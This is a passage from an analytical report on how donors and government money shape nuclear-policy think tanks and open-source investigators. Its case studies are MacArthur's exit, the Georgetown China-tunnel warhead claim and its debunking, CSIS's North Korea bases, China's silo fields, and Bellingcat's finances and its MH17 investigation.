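Leaving out foundations matters in nuclear policy because they are a large source of money, even though governments give much more. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) uses a donor association's database to put private philanthropy for nuclear issues at about $47 million a year. Quincy's total for defence companies works out at about $7 million a year across all subjects, though the two figures cover different recipients and the company figure is a minimum. Egeland and Pelopidas did not study donors who want to abolish nuclear weapons, because they judged such funding tiny by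 comparison. They may be right about abolition, but foundations also pay for a great deal of work on arms control and security.

### MacArthur's departure

Much of that money came from one donor. The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest in the United States, had supported nuclear policy work for about four decades when it decided to stop, a decision that became public in 2021. Matthew Bunn, who directs a nuclear policy project at Harvard, told Politico that the foundation had provided "something like 40 to 55 percent" of nongovernment funding worldwide (Bender, *‘A big blow’*, 2021). Toma's figures, which are better documented, put its share at about $15 million of the $47 million a year, or roughly a third, which is still a lot for one funder.

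Some groups depended on MacArthur more than that. Bunn's project got over half of its funding from the foundation. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group with an annual budget of $1.6 million, received $400,000 from it in general support (Arms Control Association, *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation stood to lose $335,000 a year from a budget of about $1.2 million, according to *'A big blow'* (Tierney, 2021), an appeal to supporters. MacArthur also funded the Middlebury Institute in Monterey, home of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, whose team disproved the claim about a secret nuclear facility in Tehran.

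Refusing money from interested parties can increase this kind of dependence. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by scientists who had worked on the bomb, takes no money from governments or companies that develop or deploy nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association took none from nuclear weapons producers in 2020. Both avoided an obvious conflict of interest but relied heavily on MacArthur.

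In 2015 the foundation set itself the goal of ending production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminating the stockpiles by 2025. It left after a review concluded that it no longer had a "line of sight" to that goal, not because it disliked anyone's findings. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, was puzzled that it did not choose another goal. A research group has little control over whether governments stop producing plutonium, so a monitor could have published accurate, useful work every year and still lost its grant. Wilson Center researchers similarly link the earlier exits of the W. Alton Jones, Ford and Hewlett foundations to a lack of policy change the foundations could point to.

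None of the grantees quoted by Bender complained of interference. But a group that gets half its income from one donor is as vulnerable to a change in that donor's strategy as to its displeasure. Its staff may also censor themselves because they know how much income the group would lose if the donor refused further funding. A donor's promise never to interfere, even if sincere, does not remove either problem.

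### Who replaced the money

MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) covers the wind-down, when the foundation spent a final $30 million or so. Ten established organisations shared $12.8 million in flexible support. Nearly half of them found at least some replacement funding, but most still doubted that they could carry on as before. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, partly because money was short. Grantees had reason to be polite in an evaluation that MacArthur commissioned, so their worries deserve more weight than their expressions of gratitude.

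Egeland and Pelopidas expected MacArthur's departure to increase the relative influence of arms companies and governments. Foundations had left the field before. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a count of 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984 and 25 by 1994. Many groups had already turned to government grants after Ford and W. Alton Jones withdrew in the first decade of this century, though those grants later shrank as well. There is less evidence that MacArthur's own grantees turned to governments.

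New philanthropists entered the field. Longview Philanthropy, which directs donors' money towards reducing catastrophic risks, hired Carl Robichaud to help lead its nuclear security programme. He had run nuclear grants at the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the field's other large foundation donor. Longview said it expected to give around $10 million a year for nuclear security, which Toma calculated would leave a gap of about $5 million a year if nothing else changed.

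The new donors also have their own priorities. Robichaud argues that a nuclear war could make other threats to humanity's survival worse even if it did not cause extinction. Toma told donors who wanted to orient the field towards global catastrophic risks that their money would go unusually far. A fund at Founders Pledge, another philanthropic organisation, supported Toma's report. A research group whose subject fits these priorities has a good chance of replacing its MacArthur grant, but one that works on something less dramatic may not, even if its findings are sound.

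In April 2025 Carnegie announced a $10.2 million consortium, initially planned to run for two years, with Longview, Founders Pledge, the peacebuilding organisation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. Carnegie passes proposals to the members, each member decides independently what to fund, and matching money may be available for the projects it chooses. Persbo and Seyle, who both work for PAX sapiens, hope that this will reverse the decline. Applicants get several chances of being funded, but the members also discuss proposals with each other, so their opinions could converge and they might all reject an unfashionable project.

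### Core grants, project grants and notice

Estefanía Terán Valdez of On Think Tanks argued at the Quincy panel that the structure of funding matters more than its source. Her organisation's survey drew 297 usable responses from think tanks in 95 countries, and 20% of respondents relied on a single donor for at least 80% of their income. She said that short project grants limit a think tank's research agenda even when the grants come from many funders.

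Project funding can come very close to buying a report because, unlike core funding, it gives the donor a specific product to approve. According to the Quincy Institute's brief, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, received $250,000 in 2016 for a private study of whether the UAE should join an arrangement that restricts missile and drone exports. The center's chief executive sent the proposal to the UAE's ambassador and asked whether it was what he had in mind. The ambassador later wrote that the finished study would help push the debate "in the right direction."

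Other evidence supports Terán Valdez's claim that how funding is structured matters more than its source. One of Egeland and Pelopidas's interviewees worked at an institute whose main funder could not easily withdraw, and found that somewhat reassuring, though deterrence and disarmament remained sensitive subjects. MacArthur's grantees called its multiyear general support invaluable. Toma writes that small, restricted grants make it hard to take risks or attract talent. But nearly all of this is testimony from people who receive core funding or want more of it. Nobody has compared the findings of analysts on core grants with those of similar analysts on project grants, so the claim remains unproven.

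Core funding is also risky when most of it comes from one donor. Losing a core grant can leave an organisation unable to pay its staff, whereas losing a project grant stops only that project. The organisation's survival can then depend on how much warning the donor gives. The think tank in Egeland and Pelopidas's interviews closed after its main donor withdrew suddenly, while MacArthur's grantees had nearly three years to look for other money.

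## Satellite analysts of China and North Korea: how errors were caught and how governments responded

Other people can check the claims that analysts make from satellite pictures, so we can often find out whether the analysts were right as well as who paid them. Three of their claims about Asian missile forces became international news between 2011 and 2021. A Georgetown University study wrongly suggested that China might have ten times as many nuclear warheads as most experts believed. The Washington think tank CSIS correctly identified missile bases in North Korea, but press coverage presented them as proof that the North had deceived American negotiators. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) found missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert, and the US military publicly endorsed the discovery.

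### A warhead count from tunnels

After an earthquake struck Sichuan in 2008, Chinese news reports described thousands of radiation technicians rushing to the region. The chairman of a committee at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body that counters weapons of mass destruction, asked Phillip Karber, a volunteer on the committee, to find out why. Karber, a former Pentagon strategist who taught arms control at Georgetown, enlisted his students to help.

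About two dozen Georgetown students took part in a three-year study of China's missile tunnels, according to The Fiscal Times' *Georgetown Students Expose China's Nuclear Weapons Secrets* (2011). They gathered military journals, blog posts, satellite images, a restricted army manual and two television dramas about Chinese missile troops. Their evidence for the tunnels was good. The Chinese military announced in December 2009 that it had dug about 5,000 kilometres of them, and the students worked out where several were and roughly which missiles were inside.

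The project seems to have cost little, though accounts of who paid differ. The Fiscal Times reports that Karber bought the computers, gave the students rooms in his house and found small grants for those who worked through the summer. Georgetown University's *GU Students Help Discover China's Hidden Nuclear Tunnels* says some students took part instead of writing a term paper. But Michael Turner, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on nuclear forces, said at the hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Modernization in Russia and China* (2012) that the Defense Threat Reduction Agency had commissioned the study. He may have meant only that the request came from the agency's committee. The critics attacked the study's evidence and mostly ignored its funding.

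The study's weakness was inferring the number of warheads from the tunnels. Most estimates at the time ran from 80 to 400, and Karber suggested there could be as many as 3,000. In an interview for WHQR's *Team Ignites Debate Over China's Nuclear Tunnels* (2011), he said Chinese writings recommended about a mile between missiles in a tunnel. With 3,000 miles of tunnel, he said, it was fair to ask whether the force was larger than people believed. He also defended raising a figure of 2,350 warheads from a Chinese online encyclopedia, but insisted he did not know the true number.

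The length of a tunnel shows at most how many missiles would fit inside. Gregory Kulacki, a China analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argued that the tunnels could even suggest a smaller arsenal, because China's leaders might think they needed fewer weapons to strike back if those weapons were more likely to survive an attack.

### Where the number came from

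Karber's slides cited Chinese blog posts for the warhead figures. *The Sources of Karber's Sources* (Kulacki, 2011), a post on the group's website, describes how Kulacki traced the figures back. The bloggers were asking questions about numbers they had seen online. Those numbers came from a September 1995 article in *The Trend*, a Hong Kong magazine run by opponents of the Chinese Communist Party. The article's author used the pseudonym "Counter Left."

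Kulacki went to Hong Kong to find the article. Another blog post on Karber's slide mentioned a 1986 article by Bradley Hahn, an American naval officer, in the British journal *Navy International*. Kulacki found Hahn's article in a library at Caltech. The two articles divided up China's arsenal in much the same way.

| Share of China's warheads | Hahn, 1986 | *The Trend*, 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs | 44% | 40% |
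| Strategic missiles | 34% | 34% |
| Tactical missiles | 20% | 25% |
| Nuclear mines | 2% | 1% |

A sister magazine published from the same office had also run an article on China's arsenal two weeks before. The article appeared in 1995, but its count stopped in 1985 at 1,245 warheads, close to Hahn's estimate of about 1,230 by 1986. Kulacki concluded that the apparently secret Chinese figure was probably an old American estimate, much of which later proved mistaken. The resemblance does not prove copying, which Kulacki presents as one possible explanation. Even if the magazine had its own source, nobody had shown that the source was reliable.

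Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute, who worked with Kulacki on the search, explained how the figure had spread. Yang Zheng's *China's Nuclear Arsenal* (1996) circulated an anonymous post from Usenet, an early internet forum. The post quoted a mathematician's claim that *The Trend* had taken its total of 2,350 from an internal Chinese defence ministry document. *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011), a post on Lewis's blog Arms Control Wonk, says the mathematician misremembered and the magazine cited no such document. Kulacki writes that the magazine did claim one. It is odd that Lewis and Kulacki disagree, since both had the same article. On either account, nobody outside the magazine had seen a document.

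Lewis had already rebutted an estimate of 2,000 warheads, based on an essay under Yang's name, in 2004. He revised the rebuttal for the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) because the estimate was still circulating. Despite this correction, a former Pentagon official revived a similar estimate two years later.

### Checking the estimate against plutonium

Hans Kristensen of FAS could check the figure of 3,000 warheads without knowing where it came from. In *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, a post on the federation's website, he calculated what an arsenal of that size would require. Three thousand modern warheads would take 9 to 12 tons of plutonium and 45 to 75 tons of highly enriched uranium. Outside experts estimated that China's remaining stocks held about 1.8 tons of plutonium, roughly a fifth of the minimum, and 16 tons of highly enriched uranium, roughly a third.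 The study had also counted every missile as a possible nuclear carrier, including short-range types that mostly carry ordinary explosives. Kristensen's own estimate was about 240 warheads.

Kristensen also checked the study's claim that a valley near Kunming was a base for the DF-31, a long-range missile carried on a large truck. He laid a picture of the truck over the satellite image at the same scale and found that the roads and tunnel entrances were too narrow for it. He thought the site looked more like a munitions depot. He published the coordinates, so anyone could repeat the check.

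The standard estimates assumed that China had stopped making material for weapons in 1991 and had taken none from its civilian reactors, and Karber was right that outsiders could not be sure of either. He noted that China had hidden a reactor complex under a mountain for 25 years, but by his own account that reactor was never used, so it cannot have supplied any plutonium. He also liked to tell students that the United States had once offered Russia 20,000 containers for its warheads, and that Russian generals had said they needed 40,000. American estimates of China, however, had tended to be too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have 818 warheads by 1994, a total that Kristensen says China never reached. Karber's arguments justified more uncertainty about the estimate of 240 warheads, but not a figure of 3,000.

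The critics had interests too. The Carnegie Corporation and the Ploughshares Fund, which works to reduce nuclear dangers, paid for Kristensen's post. The Fiscal Times observed that the strongest condemnation came from experts who feared the study would help people who wanted to keep large arsenals. A reader could therefore have dismissed the rebuttal as easily as the study, but would still have had to explain where the missing plutonium came from. Because that argument could be checked, it mattered more than the critics' motives.

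Karber changed his slides under this pressure but did not abandon the source. Before a talk on 7 December 2011, he replaced his graph of the total arsenal with one of warheads made per year (Kulacki (2011), in *Prof. Karber Adjusts His Report on China’s Nuclear Arsenal*). A later version restored the figure of 2,350 and labelled it Chinese data from 1995. It cited another blog post, whose first sentence named *The Trend* (Kulacki (2011), in *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue*). Kulacki offered to review any better evidence with Karber and his students.

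### Why Congress stayed interested

Turner's subcommittee held its hearing in October 2011, before the study was published. Congress was considering cuts of up to 10% to the budget of the agency that maintains American warheads, and the Arms Control Association's *China Cited by Foes of Nuclear Budget Cuts* describes how opponents of the cuts increasingly pointed to China's secrecy. Doug Lamborn, a Republican from Colorado, entered the study's summary into the record and asked whether China could be enlarging its stockpile in the tunnels unnoticed. Lewis, also a witness, told him that one of the study's citations led to a teenage girl's blog, which repeated numbers somebody had made up on the internet. Lamborn then asked the next witness about the tunnels.

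The rebuttals did not end this interest. In April 2012 the subcommittee drafted a bill that would have required the military to study how to attack the tunnels and the Pentagon to commission an outside review of estimates of China's arsenal. The Free Beacon, a conservative news site, reported on the bill and noted that intelligence officials insisted the Georgetown study was wrong. That August General Robert Kehler, who led US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, told journalists he believed China had several hundred warheads, in line with the intelligence agencies' view (Kristensen, in *STRATCOM Commander Rejects High Estimates for Chinese Nuclear Arsenal*). Even so, the defence act that President Obama signed in January 2013 ordered Strategic Command to report on whether it could neutralise the tunnels, according to a Defense News article reposted by the China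 Speakers Bureau.

The tunnels existed, and military planners had reason to ask about them whatever was inside, so the law was not necessarily a victory for the 3,000 figure. Some Pentagon officials said Karber's work had helped get the tunnels into the department's annual report on China, which may have been useful. But the members of Congress who most wanted to spend more on nuclear weapons had little reason to separate the good evidence about tunnels from the bad evidence about warheads.

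Kehler's statement suggests that an official's private knowledge can outweigh his institution's interests. He rejected the claim of a larger Chinese arsenal even though it would have strengthened his command's case for new weapons. But his answer also suited the White House, because the Obama administration wanted smaller arsenals. *Meet the Nuclear Sleuths Shaking Up U.S. Spycraft*, a later Politico article by Amy Zegart, also calls the students' findings incorrect.

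### North Korea's missile bases and the word "deception"

CSIS published its report on North Korea on 12 November 2018, five months after President Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore. Its researchers said they had located 13 of an estimated 20 missile bases that North Korea had never declared, and described one, Sakkanmol, in detail. Commercial satellite images showed tunnel entrances, support buildings and signs of upkeep there. The base was for short-range missiles, which could hit South Korea but not the United States.

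The New York Times reported the findings under a headline that said the bases suggested "a great deception." The newspaper contrasted North Korea's offer to dismantle a launch site with its continued work at the hidden bases. Supporters of the talks objected that North Korea had not broken any promise. The Singapore statement did not require it to declare or close its bases. The main image of Sakkanmol also dated from March 2018, before the two leaders met, so it could not show what Kim had done since the meeting.

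CSIS was partly responsible for the framing. It had called the bases "undeclared," which implies a duty to declare them, and had written of North Korean "deception," although it meant the camouflage that protects missile units from attack. The UN Security Council had, however, ordered North Korea to abandon its ballistic missile programme. The bases were evidence that North Korea was still defying that order, as it had for years, but not that it had tricked Trump.

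At Sakkanmol, readers could check the image for tunnels, but they had to consult diplomatic texts to learn what North Korea had promised. This distinction was easy to lose because, as *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* remarks, people take an image as irrefutable proof but treat a text as open to dispute.

Both governments dismissed the story the next day. A spokesman for South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, said that South Korean and American intelligence already knew about the base, and that North Korea had never agreed to close it. Trump tweeted that the story was inaccurate and "fake news," but also that his government knew all about the sites and that nothing unusual was happening there. By saying they already knew, both governments in effect confirmed the finding, though they rejected the alarm over it. The two presidents had staked a great deal on the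 talks, so the report was unwelcome regardless of its accuracy.

Critics on the left attacked CSIS over its funding. The journalist Tim Shorrock, writing in The Nation, pointed to its donations from arms manufacturers, which profit when tension with North Korea is high. That money might help to explain why the think tank studies missile bases, or why it chose such a dramatic word for them, but it is no reason to doubt that the tunnels exist. Showing that the donors had affected the report would require evidence about how CSIS chose its subject, timing or wording, which the donor list alone does not provide.

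The talks collapsed in Hanoi in February 2019, and North Korea resumed tests of short-range missiles that May. The tests supported CSIS's view that such missiles deserved attention, but because they came after the talks had failed, they did not settle the argument over whether North Korea had been deceptive during them. CSIS went on publishing studies of individual bases, and the finding itself has held up.

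Zegart's 2023 presentation for the Department of Energy also lists harder crisis management among the risks of open-source analysis. Sakkanmol is a mild example. Intelligence agencies could have told two presidents about the base privately, but publication forced both to respond within a day and made it harder for them to keep talking. That may be a good reason for a monitor to word its headline carefully, but it doesn't justify withholding an accurate finding, since a government that is negotiating will nearly always prefer silence.

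### Silos in the Chinese desert

In June 2021 Decker Eveleth, a researcher working with Lewis at Middlebury, found 119 nearly identical construction sites near the city of Yumen, in Gansu province. Inflatable domes covered many of them. Analysts knew to look for such domes because similar ones had appeared over silos at a known Chinese missile training area. A month later Matt Korda and Kristensen of FAS reported a second field of about 110 silos near Hami, in neighbouring Xinjiang. An analyst at a US Air Force research institute, rather than a nongovernment monitor, then identified a third field in Inner Mongolia.

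Some Chinese commentators and social media users suggested that the sites at Yumen were a wind farm. Gansu does have some of the largest wind farms in the world, and the base of a turbine under construction can look like a round hole from above. But the domes, cable trenches and buildings that looked like launch centres made little sense for a wind farm. As builders took the domes down, analysts could see silo covers in later commercial satellite images, not turbine towers. The Pentagon's annual reports on China then described three new silo fields, and by 2023 the Pentagon was counting at least 300 finished silos.

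Lewis and his colleagues also treated the number of silos and the number of warheads as separate questions, a distinction Karber's study had not made. Lewis pointed out that China might leave many silos empty and move a smaller number of missiles among them, so that an attacker would have to aim at every silo.

Strategic Command responded to the FAS report in a public post that said people were now discovering what the command had been warning about all along. This reply fits Good Authority's judgment that the command had probably already known about the sites. The images were still useful to the command because officials could point to them without revealing what their own satellites could see. The command endorsed the findings while it was asking Congress to pay for new missiles and submarines, and the endorsement did not create the kind of diplomatic problem that the North Korean bases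 had created for Trump.

The finding was both true and convenient, so the endorsement alone is not enough to tell which mattered more to the command. Its earlier rejection of the Georgetown estimate is slight evidence that truth mattered. Under different commanders, it rejected one claim of a Chinese build-up and accepted another, and it followed the evidence both times. Outsiders should still be cautious about treating official approval as a test of accuracy, because the command could have said nothing about a finding it knew to be true but embarrassing.

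The discovery of the silos is also some evidence against the charge that foundations buy the conclusions they want, because analysts who followed their donors' preferences would probably not have published it. MacArthur, which wanted fewer nuclear weapons, had funded Middlebury, and both groups that found the silos had earlier attacked Karber for exaggerating. In 2011 Lewis told Congress that large increases in China's nuclear forces did not appear to be under way. Ten years later he helped reveal such an increase, and advocates of a larger American arsenal used the finding to support their case.

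The silos did not vindicate Karber's warning of a larger arsenal either. In the early 2020s, the Pentagon still estimated that China had only hundreds of warheads. China's decision to build more a decade later does not mean that it was hiding thousands in 2011.

### What error cost

The main consequence of Karber's mistake was ridicule. Lewis called the claims "utter nonsense" and accused him of doing no real research. Karber fared better outside the field, where the former UN ambassador John Bolton praised the students on Fox News, Georgetown published an admiring account, and officials in the office of the defence secretary had received a briefing. According to Lewis, the Washington Post, which had spread the story widely, would not print his letter of correction or Kulacki's. Open-source analysts don't need a licence, so the main penalty for error is that other specialists stop believing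 them, which matters less to an analyst whose audience is in Congress.

Much of the burden fell instead on the people who checked the work. Lewis complained that it was far easier to repeat a number from the internet than to fly to Hong Kong and look for its source. Kulacki spent months on the search, and Kristensen's rebuttal depended on foundation grants. Peers caught the error quickly and thoroughly, but only because a few organisations had staff with the time and knowledge to check it. The supply of such people depends on donors, so false claims may last longer as nuclear philanthropy shrinks.

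FAS has tried to increase the number of trained analysts. In July 2025 it brought more than two dozen newer analysts to Washington for a week of training, which Carnegie paid for. FAS's *Training the next generation of nuclear analysts* describes lessons in judging primary sources, recognising bias and not sacrificing accuracy to publish first. In one exercise, participants calculated how much plutonium a reactor had produced.

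## Bellingcat and the Yale Humanitarian Research Lab: investigators with government money

The British blogger Eliot Higgins launched Bellingcat, an investigative group, on 14 July 2014, three days before a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine. Its first funding was about £50,000 from the public, raised on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. It later received grants from the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), an American foundation funded mainly by Congress, and critics still cite those grants as evidence that Bellingcat works for Western governments. The Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale's School of Public Health received money directly from the US State Department to trace Ukrainian children deported to Russia, but lost that funding in 2025.

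### Bellingcat's income

In 2019 the Dutch foundation that runs Bellingcat earned 55% of its income from workshops and talks, according to Bellingcat's *Annual Accounts 2020* (2021). The NED first appears in those accounts in 2020, with €112,524. Earlier grants may be missing, because a British company also employed some of the staff until April 2020.

The NED's contribution nearly doubled to €212,229 the next year, or just under 10% of income. Bellingcat's *Annual Accounts 2021* (2022) show only one larger donor, the Dutch Postcode Lottery. The NED project paid for free Russian-language workshops for journalists and human rights researchers in Russia, Ukraine, Central Asia and the Caucasus. The project had ended by the time Bellingcat's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) came out.

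| Year | Total income | From the NED | From the EU and similar bodies | Workshops and talks, share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | €0.92 million | none | none | 55% |
| 2020 | €1.72 million | €112,524 | €3,876 | 35% |
| 2021 | €2.20 million | €212,229 | €16,801 | 29% |
| 2022 | €3.60 million | none named | €162,703 | 13% |
| 2023 | €4.46 million | none named | €77,165 | 16% |
| 2024 | €10.66 million | none named | €62,172 | 5% |

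Most of the jump in 2024 came from Jack Dorsey, who co-founded Twitter. In May of that year, Bellingcat (2024) announced a donation from StartSmall, his philanthropic initiative. Bellingcat's *Consolidated Annual Accounts 2024* (2025) put it at €4.8 million, or 45% of the year's income. A policy that Bellingcat (2025) revised the following February says no funder should provide more than 15% of the annual budget. Dorsey's gift would have been three times that limit.

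The gift is less worrying than the percentage suggests because Bellingcat saved most of it. Its general reserve rose from €1.6 million to €7.3 million, which is more than the €5.35 million it planned to spend in 2025. Dorsey could therefore stop giving without putting salaries at immediate risk.

### Direct and indirect government money

Bellingcat has long said that it takes no money directly from national governments. Whether its grants from the National Endowment for Democracy (NED) count depends on how one interprets "directly." The NED is legally a private nonprofit, but Congress appropriates 95% of its funding, according to its *Statement on NED’s Funding Disruption and Program Suspensions*. Declassified UK, an investigative site critical of British foreign policy, pointed to this structure as the loophole in Bellingcat's rule.

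The site also reported that in 2020 Bellingcat was a founding partner in the Open Information Partnership, an alliance against disinformation that the British Foreign Office paid for entirely. It could not establish whether Bellingcat got any of the money, because the Foreign Office said it held no records. Bellingcat's accounts for 2020 show €54,511 from Zinc Network, the London communications agency that ran the partnership, and €65,428 from Adam Smith International, a consultancy that does a lot of work for British aid programmes. The accounts class these as payments for specific projects but don't name the projects, so a link to the partnership is plausible but unproven. Together with the NED grant and a small payment from Chemonics, an American aid contractor, they made up a modest share of that year's income, about 14%, but the accounts' line for governments shows only €3,876.

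The rule has since become stricter. Bellingcat's *Fundraising Policy* (2022) allowed money from a private foundation that accepted government funds, provided the foundation was independent of any national government. The 2025 version bars funding from "institutions acting as intermediate distributors of government funds." It makes an exception for independent public foundations that get some of their money from governments, but the NED would be hard to fit into that exception. The policy still allows European Union and United Nations money for specific projects. The EU has its own foreign policy and has imposed sanctions on Russia, so drawing the line there is partly a matter of convenience.

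### Following the launcher that shot down MH17

Flight MH17 was carrying 298 people from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur when it came down in territory held by Russian-backed separatists. Russia blamed Ukraine. Local people had posted photographs and videos of a Buk, a tracked vehicle that fires anti-aircraft missiles, being hauled through the area on a trailer.

Few of these pictures came with a reliable place or time, so Bellingcat and its volunteers had to work out both. To geolocate a picture, an investigator picks out fixed features, such as a junction, a row of trees or a shop sign, and searches satellite and street-level images for a spot with the same features arranged the same way. The investigator then estimates the time of day from the shadows. Put in order, the pictures showed the launcher moving east on 17 July from Donetsk through Zuhres and Torez to Snizhne, a few kilometres from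 where investigators later placed the launch.

One video showed a Buk with a missile missing, apparently on its way out. Russia's defence ministry said the video was filmed in a Ukrainian-controlled town and cited its own reading of a billboard in the frame as proof. Bellingcat and others matched the billboard and the surrounding buildings to separatist-held Luhansk.

Bellingcat then traced where the launcher had come from. In late June 2014, people in Russia had posted videos of a military convoy travelling from Kursk towards the Ukrainian border. One of its Buks had a partly illegible number that began with 3 and ended with 2. Bellingcat compared it with the launcher in the Ukrainian pictures and found the same pattern of damage along the side skirt above the tracks, as well as matching marks on the body. Launchers of the same model pick up different damage in use, so these marks could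 identify a particular vehicle. Soldiers' social media pages tied the convoy to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, based in Kursk. Bellingcat published the match in the autumn of 2014 and later identified the launcher as number 332.

A Joint Investigation Team of police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine ran the criminal inquiry. In September 2016 the team announced that the launcher had come from Russia and returned there. In May 2018 it named the 53rd Brigade, three and a half years after Bellingcat had.

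The agreement between them is somewhat weaker confirmation than it looks, because the team used many of the same pictures and Bellingcat had given it an uncensored copy of a report on the brigade's soldiers. But the team also had the wreckage and intercepted phone calls and could question witnesses, and any of this evidence could have contradicted Bellingcat's account.

### What the Dutch court relied on

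On 17 November 2022 the District Court of The Hague convicted in absentia two Russians, Igor Girkin and Sergey Dubinskiy, and a Ukrainian, Leonid Kharchenko, of murder and of causing the crash. It acquitted a fourth defendant, Oleg Pulatov. The judges found that a Buk missile fired from farmland near the village of Pervomaiskyi had brought down the plane.

The judges based this on missile fragments from the wreckage and the bodies of the crew, intercepted conversations that phone-mast records helped to confirm, witness statements, satellite images, and pictures of the launcher on the road. Forensic experts had examined the pictures for signs of tampering. Bellingcat had made some of them famous, but the judges relied on the pictures and the expert examination rather than on Bellingcat's interpretation. The judges did not establish who had fired the missile, or why.

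The verdict therefore supports Bellingcat's central finding but does not show that a court would accept its work as evidence on its own. Other judges have been more willing to use Bellingcat's work. The group lists a Berlin court's acceptance of its digital evidence among its achievements for 2021, the year that court convicted a Russian of murdering a Chechen exile in a city park.

Russia rejected the Dutch verdict as political, and in July 2025 it also rejected a European Court of Human Rights ruling that it was responsible for the crash. By then the evidence had held up through a police inquiry and a long trial in which one defendant's lawyers contested it. More evidence of this kind will not persuade a government that regards the courts as part of the conspiracy.

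### "Western propaganda"

Komisar (2025), in *Are Bellingcat and the OCCRP ‘Independent’ Media?*, calls Bellingcat a propaganda operation that the United States, Britain and other Western European countries fund to portray Russia as an enemy. Bellingcat's audited accounts for 2024 don't support the claim about funding, since they list no national government among the named donors and the EU's share was 0.6%.

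However, outsiders can't check the whole list of donors. Anonymous grants from nonprofits and companies came to €2.1 million in 2024, about a fifth of income, and the accounts also leave some smaller donors unnamed. The main reason is Russian law. Russia, which accuses Bellingcat of serving hidden paymasters, labelled it a "foreign agent" in 2021 and an "undesirable organisation" in 2022. The second label exposes its funders to prosecution in Russia. Bellingcat warned its donors, and many asked it to withhold their names. Its auditors know who they are, and its policy limits publicly anonymous money to half the budget.

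The dates of the MH17 investigation count against the weak form of the charge, that government money made Bellingcat more useful to the West than it would otherwise have been. Kennard and Curtis, who investigated the NED for Declassified UK, say its push into British media began in 2016. Bellingcat had traced the launcher to Kursk by the end of 2014, when it relied on crowdfunding and volunteers. The NED cannot have bought that finding, though it may well have chosen to fund Bellingcat because of it.

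Bellingcat's supporters give a simpler answer, that the evidence is public and anyone can check it, whoever paid. This answer works well for MH17, where even a hostile reader can open the Luhansk video, find the billboard and reach the same street. It works less well for some later investigations. To identify the Russian agents who poisoned Sergei Skripal in England and Alexei Navalny in Siberia, Bellingcat used passport files, travel records and phone data, some of them bought from illicit sellers in Russia. Other news organisations worked on the same cases and could examine the records, but an ordinary reader could not.

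### Who gets investigated

Readers also can't learn from public evidence what the investigators didn't examine. Every finding about Russia could be correct even if nobody looked at a comparable crime by an American ally.

Bellingcat has investigated some Western governments and their allies. It examined air strikes in Yemen by the Saudi-led coalition, which the United States and Britain were arming. Its volunteers helped the research group Forensic Architecture locate incidents in which migrants were pushed back into the Aegean, a practice for which Greece has faced much criticism. In 2024 it documented the destruction of property in Gaza. In 2021, when the NED grant was at its largest, it revealed that American soldiers had put nuclear weapons secrets on public flashcard sites, and the Pentagon and the Dutch defence ministry tightened their security. This last case is weaker evidence of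 independence than it seems, because the story embarrassed the Pentagon but also alerted it to a leak it would have wanted to fix.

These examples refute the claim that Bellingcat treats Western governments and their allies as off limits, but they don't show that it selects its subjects even-handedly overall. Showing that would require comparing how often Bellingcat investigates each government with how often each does something that warrants investigation, and the second number is very hard to estimate.

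Bellingcat's tilt towards Russia may also have causes other than money. Russian soldiers posted a great deal about themselves in 2014, and Russia's black market in personal data has no close Western equivalent. Language skills also matter. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Bellingcat built a team of 11 around native Ukrainian and Russian speakers. It had only two volunteers with Arabic for its planned work on the Middle East and North Africa.

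The clearest sign of a funder shaping Bellingcat's subject matter is a project the EU paid for on how the QAnon conspiracy theory was spreading across Europe. Bellingcat produced articles, workshops and a monitoring tool for it. The subject was reasonable and nobody hid the arrangement, but a year of staff time on QAnon left less time for other subjects. In 2025 Bellingcat still described its largest institutional donations as mostly core funding, which is not tied to particular projects.

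### A weak method and a sound conclusion

One of Bellingcat's best-known errors also concerned MH17. Russia's defence ministry had published satellite images that supposedly showed Ukrainian Buks in suspicious positions around the time of the crash. In May 2015 Bellingcat reported that the ministry had altered the images. It relied heavily on error level analysis, a technique that looks for parts of an image whose compression differs from the rest, though such differences can have innocent causes. Jens Kriese, a German specialist in image forensics, told *Der Spiegel* that the method was too subjective to prove manipulation, and the magazine publicly regretted reporting the claim so uncritically.

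Bellingcat stood by its conclusion but looked for better evidence. It obtained a commercial satellite picture from the day of the crash, in which details on the ground did not match the Russian version. A year later Jeffrey Lewis and his colleagues at Middlebury, who went on to find the Chinese silos, ran the Russian images through professional forensic software and also concluded that someone had altered them.

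The conclusion held up, but Bellingcat deserves only partial credit for how it handled the mistake. Within weeks, it added the evidence it should have had at the start. However, it did not withdraw the report or clearly concede that the original method was inadequate. Readers who trusted error level analysis because Bellingcat had used it would have learned more about the method from critics than from Bellingcat.

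Bellingcat's checks have since become more formal. In 2021 it began sending all highly sensitive stories to outside media lawyers before publication, and admitted that, as a young and fast-growing organisation, it had not fully settled its editorial standards until then. It also set aside €45,000 that year for two legal cases against the foundation and its staff. Part of its general reserve is for unexpected litigation.

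### The Yale lab and the missing children

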